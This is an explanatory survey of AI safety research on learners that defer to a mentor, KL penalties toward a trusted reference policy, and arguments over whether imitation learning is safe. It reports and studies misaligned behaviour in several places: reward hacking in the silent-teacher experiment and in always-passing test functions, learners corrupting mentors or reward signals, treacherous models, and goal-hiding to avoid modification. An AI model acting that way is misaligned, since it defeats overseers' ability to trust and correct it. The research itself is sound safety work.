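The exponent rises because the number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Covering a line of length 1 at a spacing of 0.001 takes about a thousand points, and covering a square takes about a million. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the method would need a much more compact description of the state. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting from recorded data, so the learner would not have to cover the whole space with questions.

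They also assume that the learner can measure exactly how far a state is from those it knows. This requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built, though the learner doesn't need to know L or how to describe the state in full. The learner must also see the complete state and know which set of policies includes the mentor's.

Unlike Kosoy's method, this one handles infinitely many states and doesn't need to calculate probabilities over hypotheses. But it cannot learn to do better than a mediocre mentor, because it never uses the rewards. In the example with three roads, the learner would copy the mentor's choices.

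### Pessimism about events that have never happened

A designer may not be able to list the traps or say which states are similar. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an idealised learner for this case. The learner assigns a probability to each world model in a countable, possibly infinite set, and updates the probabilities from experience. A model's predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far.

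To choose an action, the learner collects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then follows the policy whose worst-case return across these models is highest. A higher β brings in more models and makes the learner more cautious.

A learner this cautious would hardly explore, so it also needs a way to discover what the mentor can do. At each step it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the return the mentor would earn under them. It lets the mentor act if this return exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case return is zero. The chance of deferring to the mentor approaches zero over time, and the learner's expected future return eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

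The safety result applies to any event that a program of limited complexity can recognise. If such an event has never happened, the learner probably won't be the first to cause it. Suppose a factory robot has never opened a certain valve. One of its world models agrees with the true model in every respect until the valve opens, after which all rewards are zero forever. While the valve stays shut, no experience can count against this model. If β is high enough, the robot always considers this model, so opening the valve has a worst-case return of zero. The robot then either finds a better action or asks the mentor.

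The designers don't need to know that the valve is dangerous, or even that it exists. The probability that the guarantee holds is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

Here w is the probability the learner initially assigns to the true world model, and c is the ratio of the disaster model's initial probability to w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a long time first can make w much larger, because experience raises the probability of the true model.

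A learner with this kind of pessimism can still do better than its mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The learner comes to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is, because the mentor takes both actions and the learner is free to prefer the better one.

Cohen and Hutter do not estimate how long this takes. Their guarantee about returns starts from the learner's current situation, so a learner in Hell would satisfy it. Only the safety result protects against traps, and only if the mentor never enters the trap first.

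### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect with a simpler learner and show how fast it learns. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, for some large L that the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the learner expects them to continue if nothing changes. Trying something new could then improve its rewards only slightly and, as far as it knows, could lead to a reward as low as −L.

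Most of the time, the learner simply maximises its expected return. A mentor takes over in two cases:

- The safety trigger applies when the learner's expected return, averaged per step, falls to −1 or below. A mentor then acts for one step, and the learner checks again.
- The random trigger applies with a probability of t^(−1/3) at step t. A mentor chosen at random then acts for a longer stretch, so that the learner can see where the mentor's strategy leads.

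Suppose the learner assigns probability p to a permanent reward of −L. Its expected return is then at most 1 − (L + 1)p, which falls to the safety trigger's threshold of −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, the learner calls a mentor if it believes there is a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster.

The learner's beliefs cover every environment that a computer program can simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of these environments behave normally until a particular moment and give −L forever after. Such an environment gets substantial weight if a short program can pick out the moment, such as "stop when the valve first opens". Picking out an ordinary moment from thousands like it takes a much longer program. Ebtekar and Cohen measure a moment's novelty by the length of the shortest program that picks it out, with shorter programs meaning greater novelty.

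Their safety theorem follows from this. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises some event. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a fixed constant, the learner never causes the event until a mentor has done so. A mentor therefore has to be the first to do anything that is easy to describe, so if the mentors would never open the valve, the learner won't open it either.

Each extra bit in the description doubles the L required. An event that takes 40 bits to recognise requires an L of about a trillion times 2^C. A larger L also makes the learner ask for help more readily. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the safety trigger applies is finite, but their upper bound grows in proportion to L.

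The regret is of order T^(2/3+ε) for any small positive ε. More precisely, on all but about that many of the first T steps, the learner's expected return from then on is at least close to the best mentor's, excluding mentors that the random trigger hardly ever selects. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the run. This guarantee also starts from the learner's current situation, so it does not cover traps the learner has already entered.

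The share of steps that the mentors control approaches zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the random trigger gives the mentors control for about 230 steps at a time around step one million, and the learner acts alone for only about 100 steps in between, so the mentors still control about 70% of the steps. By step one trillion, their share is about 4%.

Besides giving a rate, Ebtekar and Cohen allow several mentors where Cohen and Hutter allow one, and their safety condition doesn't depend on how complex the true environment is. Cohen and Hutter's learner is practical only for very simple sets of models, and no program can exactly calculate the beliefs of Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs learner. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which also seem to favour simple explanations, could approximate those beliefs, but they have not tested this.

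The learner also treats good and bad novelty alike. If no mentor can reach some superhuman level of performance, and a short program can recognise that level, the learner may never reach it either. The learner might also build a successor that lacks its restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to prevent this.

| Method | When the learner asks | What the mentor must be like | What the learner earns |
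|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | When it isn't sure that the mentor might take the action | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action | Close to the best possible return |
| Plaut and colleagues | In unfamiliar states, and at random | Follows a learnable policy whose advice suits similar states | Close to the mentor's return from the same start |
| Cohen and Hutter | When the mentor seems likely to do much better, or the worst case is zero | Avoids whatever the designers fear | Eventually at least the mentor's return from the current situation |
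| Ebtekar and Cohen | When the expected return is too low, and at random | Avoids whatever the designers fear | Usually close to the best mentor's return from the current situation |

### A mentor who is safe, uncorrupted and on time

All four methods depend on the mentor for safety, because low regret relative to a careless mentor means only that the learner is about as careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell acknowledge this, and argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If nobody can fill that role, they argue, it may be better to abandon the application.

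A mentor who answers questions doesn't have to foresee disasters and needs to know only one safe thing to do. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who instead watches the agent, ready to take over, may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

The mentor has to know which actions are safe even in situations that the learner has created. In an online discussion of Kosoy's method, a critic gave the example of an AI system that asks for help when it is halfway through building a nuclear reactor. A mentor who would act sensibly alone may not understand reactors, and so may not know which next step is safe. Kosoy agreed that this is a real problem. Even if the learner behaved exactly like the mentor, the mentor could not see the reasoning behind the learner's actions, and so could not continue its work.

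To solve this, Kosoy proposed that the mentor keep a diary explaining the reasoning behind each action, and that the diary count as part of the environment. A learner that stays within what the mentor might do then has to keep a diary too. The mentor would not build a reactor without a written explanation of how it works, so the learner would not either. The critic replied that this amounts to requiring the AI system to be transparent. Kosoy answered that transparency would then follow from the method itself, without a separate technique. Kosoy had not turned the idea into a theorem, and it still depends on the learner's explanations being accurate and on the mentor understanding them.

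The learner could also corrupt the mentor, for example by deceiving or coercing the person who gives the advice, or it could interfere with the reward signal. Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) treats states in which either has happened as traps, so the learner avoids them like any other trap, provided that an uncorrupted mentor never takes an action that leads to one. *New paper* (2019), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that the same protection covers changes the learner might make to its own program that would do lasting harm.

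In the 2017 post, Kosoy called this requirement "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". It also rules out using an AI system to prevent disasters that people cannot prevent themselves, a use Kosoy cares about, because a mentor who can already avoid every catastrophe leaves none for the system to prevent. MIRI mentions a later version for this purpose, in which the learner can prevent catastrophes that the mentor could not. That version also allows the mentor a small chance of causing lasting harm, rather than requiring the chance to be exactly zero.

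Finally, the mentor has to answer in time. In all four models, the mentor's action takes effect in the same step in which the learner asks. A surgeon supervising a robot may be able to pause the operation, but a backup driver in a fast-moving car has only a second or two to understand the situation. If help takes time to arrive, the learner has to recognise danger early enough to stop safely or to keep going until it does, and none of the theorems covers this delay.

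Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available. They suggest that a learner could also become cautious through experiences that are bad but not fatal, as people do with food after serious food poisoning. In their current model, however, the learner learns only from the mentor's answers.

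## Keeping a reward-seeking learner close to trusted behaviour

A mentor can keep a learner away from irreversible mistakes, but has to be available to answer its questions. A less demanding safeguard is to first train a model to imitate a trusted person, then train the learner to pursue reward and penalise it for departing from the model's behaviour.

### Reward minus a penalty

Researchers call the cloned policy the reference policy, written π_0. The learner's policy π maximises

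expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_0)

The KL divergence here is the average of log(π/π_0) over the actions the learner takes, and β is the price of departing from the reference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best policy under this objective:

π(a) ∝ π_0(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

The learner therefore starts from the reference's probability for action a and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward r(a).

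Suppose a language model receives a reward of 0.5 for a good answer, but a flaw in the scoring gives a reward of 1 to a meaningless phrase. The reference policy uses the phrase once in 10,000 answers. The learner uses it in about 1.5% of answers with β = 0.1 and about 69% with β = 0.05. If the reference policy gave the phrase zero probability, the learner would not use it at any β.

Language-model training needs such a penalty because the reward usually comes from another network, trained on people's preferences between answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that network was trained on, where the language is also known to be reasonable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a per-token KL penalty as a widely adopted defence against reward hacking, in which a model earns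 reward in ways its designers did not intend.

### What the penalty guarantees with the real demonstrator

The hope is that the learner will avoid actions the demonstrator would almost never take. This works well if the reference is the demonstrator's true policy, because an action the demonstrator never takes then has π_0 = 0, and taking it with any positive probability makes the divergence infinite.

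The protection is weaker for actions that the demonstrator takes very rarely. If the demonstrator takes an action one time in a billion, a learner that always takes it has a divergence of log(10^9), or about 20.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A learner limited to a total divergence of 2 nats could still take that action about 11% of the time.

Limits on other measures of distance protect less. One such measure is total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest value. If the limit lets the learner move 10% of its probability, it can move all of that 10% to something the demonstrator would never do.

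### Why a learned imitation is a weaker reference

In practice the reference is an imitation of the demonstrator. Cloning trains it to give reasonable probability to the actions the demonstrator takes, but this does not ensure that it gives almost no probability to the actions the demonstrator avoids. Suppose the demonstrator never lies and the imitation lies 0.5% of the time. The imitation's error by the usual measure, KL(demonstrator ‖ imitation), is only 0.005. A learner that matches the imitation also lies 0.5% of the time and incurs no penalty, although its divergence from the demonstrator, KL(learner ‖ demonstrator), is infinite.

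Cohen and colleagues argue that more data can't solve this in unfamiliar situations. They analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could describe the demonstrator, gives more weight to shorter programs, and updates the weights from the data.

Each of these programs has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the start of 2030, and maximises reward from then on. Both programs fit all data from before 2030 equally well. The variant needs extra instructions only to recognise the event and maximise reward. If those take 20 bits, the variant has about a millionth of the original's weight. When 2030 begins, the imitator therefore still assigns a probability of about one in a million to the demonstrator starting to maximise reward.

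A reward-seeking learner can make this unlikely variant its whole policy. Doing so adds at most 20 bits of KL divergence, or about 14 nats, however long the learner acts. Most of this comes at the start, because after a few actions that only the variant predicted, the imitator assigns high probability to the variant's next actions, and following them adds almost nothing.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem puts the general limit on this cost at roughly

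K(reward) + K(event) + K(target) + d bits

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes the reward function, recognises the event, or computes a number that fixes how much return the policy aims for, and d is a constant. None of these quantities depends on what the demonstrator is like. More data helps only because simple events that had never happened eventually occur, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

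The result matters when near-maximal reward is a bad outcome, for example because the most reliable way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. It assumes a learner capable enough to find such a policy and an imitator that no computer could run exactly.

### The silent teacher

To test whether real systems behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, generated the student's replies and also served as the reference policy. After each reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a small sentiment model's rating of how positive the student's words were. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

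The researchers first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget per episode. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had learned too little.

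The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which reliably earns a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent spent much of it early on establishing the silence, and staying silent then used little more. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it couldn't establish the silence as reliably, but it spent nearly all its budget trying. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

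| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference or 10-nat agent | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference or 20-nat agent | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat or 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Lengthening the conversation while keeping the total budget fixed left empty replies about as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20, even though the average divergence per token fell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

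A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to adopt any behaviour with a reference probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt, though they did not measure it, that the teacher in even that share of real conversations keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people in the training data than from the model of them, as the theory predicts. The experiment does not test the step of the argument that says a behaviour can be simple because it maximises reward, since silence is simple for other reasons.

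Later tests found that the penalty can also block useful learning as well as harmful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model could cheat on programming tasks by defining a test function that always passed. Without a penalty, it cheated in up to 49.8% of its answers. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but it also kept accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. *GARDO* (2025) makes a similar point about image generators, where the reference is usually worse than the policy the designer wants. Its method varies the penalty according to uncertainty instead of applying it everywhere.

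*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights have little effect, because reward models proved more accurate there. This method outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments. In one of them, it stopped a model from fooling the language model that judged its mathematics.

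### A reference that is too sure of itself

The ideal imitator leaves too many possibilities open in unfamiliar situations, but a neural network trained on a few demonstrations can rule out too many. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots with continuous actions. In each state, the reference policy is a bell curve over actions, with mean μ_0 and spread σ_0. The researchers found that the spread shrinks towards zero away from the demonstrations, although it should widen there because the mean is often a poor guess.

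The KL penalty includes the term

(μ − μ_0)² / (2σ_0²)

where μ is the learner's mean action. If the two means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 for a spread of 0.1 and 1,250 for a spread of 0.01. The penalty then forces the learner to copy bad guesses in exactly the states that nobody demonstrated, and the huge gradients make training unstable.

To isolate the cause, Rudner and colleagues fixed a reference whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best return, and changed only its variance, σ_0². As they lowered the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and gradients exploded and the learner's return fell. Setting a minimum variance, rewarding the reference for randomness and averaging several networks all failed to fix the problem.

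A Gaussian process worked as the reference. It is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the recorded examples. With this reference and 25 demonstrations, a simulated hand learned to open a door 90% of the time within 100,000 steps, a quarter of the steps the previous leading method needed. Another test on the same task compared references that had identical mean actions but different uncertainty estimates. Learners reached at most 20% success with the networks' estimates and nearly 100% with the Gaussian process's. The Gaussian process is slower. With 15,000 recorded steps, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

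This remedy leaves the learner free in situations the demonstrations don't cover. That freedom helps when the reward is right, as it was for the door, but a reward-seeker can exploit it when the reward is flawed.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The alternative that Cohen and colleagues recommend uses an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It works as follows at each step:

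1. The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current probability. It keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those above it.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It picks an action with these probabilities, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act.

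Suppose one model gives a 70% probability of going left and 30% of going right, while another gives 50% to each. The imitator goes left 50% of the time, goes right 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20%. If any kept model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action without help.

As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator's probability for an action is never higher than the demonstrator's. Using the imitator as the reference therefore makes the KL penalty at least as strict as using the real demonstrator would. The probability that the true model is ever dropped is at most α/w, where w is its initial probability. Cohen and colleagues describe the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Sometimes no action fits the budget, so the learner has to stop and ask.

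In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients, using about half a million candidate models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the human agent about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of 20 runs.

The guarantees are far weaker than this. The sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities has a finite limit, so questions eventually become rare. But with two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, that limit is about 5 × 10^19, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for that many steps. Another theorem limits how likely a bad event becomes when the imitator replaces the demonstrator, but with the same numbers it guarantees nothing unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below one divided by a number with more than a million digits. An event that the demonstrator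 would never cause remains impossible as long as the true model is among those kept.

Christiano questioned how many questions the imitator would have to ask in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Cohen's post about the method. His concern was treacherous models, which predict the demonstrator perfectly until a moment when a false prediction would do serious harm. If that moment is different for each model, the imitator may need a separate question for each. Christiano thought the correct model could easily take 100 bits more to describe than a treacherous one, which would put around 2^100 treacherous models ahead of it. Cohen expected the correct model to be simpler, since a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be simpler than one of its own parts, for example if it generates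 that part by running something shorter.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the result was relevant but thought most of the danger lay in the ways neural network training differs from Bayesian updating. Nobody knows how to run the exact method on a large model. Comparing several trained networks is an obvious approximation, but Hubinger pointed out that networks trained in the same way tend to make similar predictions, so they may all make the same mistake.

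Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a related method that ordinary language models can run. It takes k models, of which the designer assumes that some s are safe without knowing which. It draws an answer from one model at random and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for the answer) / (average of all k)

If two models give an answer a probability of 0.01 and a third gives it 0.4, then with s = 2 the method accepts it 7% of the time. After R rejections, the method gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With R = 10 and a risk of one in a million for each safe model, the risk is at most one in 100,000 per prompt, but it can build up over many prompts. Separately trained models may overlap very little in the answers they give, even when all are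 safe. Cui, Fu and colleagues, in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, found that the method often gives no answer, which makes it less useful.

### When the demonstrator makes rare mistakes

Kosoy's guarantee requires a mentor who never enters a trap. When Cohen asked about mentors who do so very rarely, Kosoy said the result extends to those who are far less likely to take an unsafe action than to take the best one.

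Cohen wanted a limit on how much more likely the learner is than the mentor to make the mistake, without requiring the designer to know the mentor's error rates. Kosoy attributed the difference to their aims, because an imitator only has to match the mentor, while Kosoy's learner has to approach the best possible return, which requires stronger assumptions.

Cohen's imitator has this advantage while it only imitates, because it never chooses an action on its own more often than the mentor would. Adding a reward reduces this advantage. With a budget of 2 nats, the learner could again raise the probability of an error from one in a billion to 11%. So Cohen and colleagues' claim that their approach could keep a superhuman planner from doing something applies only to things the demonstrators never attempt.

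### Whether imitation alone is safe

A designer could avoid the problem by training the system to imitate people instead of to seek reward. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that gained control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation, which training strongly discourages.

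David Krueger gives an opposing view in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Human decisions come from planning, so a good imitator should learn to plan, but it may not plan exactly as humans do. Planning that pursues a goal without limit could be simpler to represent than planning with human limits and habits. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would quickly rule out unlimited planning, since no recorded human has ever planned that way. Krueger called a similar reply a very good argument, but still worried that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learned the human restrictions, making it dangerous in the meantime.

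The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that anything able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must itself be able to reason that way, and that such a reasoner may find that controlling people serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine inside an imitator only produces a plan, and that predicting what a person would do with the plan doesn't carry it out.

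Christiano's objection is that treacherous models might arise if a predictor gives serious weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are producing its data and waiting to insert a false prediction at a crucial moment. He considers this possible for advanced systems but not likely. Cohen and Hutter think a good predictor would give more weight to simpler explanations that produce the same data without such beings.

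Hubinger and colleagues worry that a network could develop a goal of its own, imitate well during training only to avoid modification, and then pursue that goal once deployed. Cohen and Hutter offer two replies. The first is that the goal-directed part would have no reason to believe that its choices affect anything beyond the current calculation. The second is that its only useful job in training would be to approve the imitation, which a constant "yes" could do equally well, so training should gradually remove it. They acknowledge that the second reply depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

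Another critic notes that there is no data on what people would do if they suddenly gained total power, so an imitator's resemblance to people is little comfort if it becomes that powerful. This critic still thinks imitation is probably safe, because it is unlikely to produce such power. Others doubt that imitation alone can produce a system that keeps learning over months and years as people do. If advanced abilities require training on rewards, avoiding rewards would mean giving up those abilities. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators, and regard systems trained to plan for long-term reward as a serious extinction risk.
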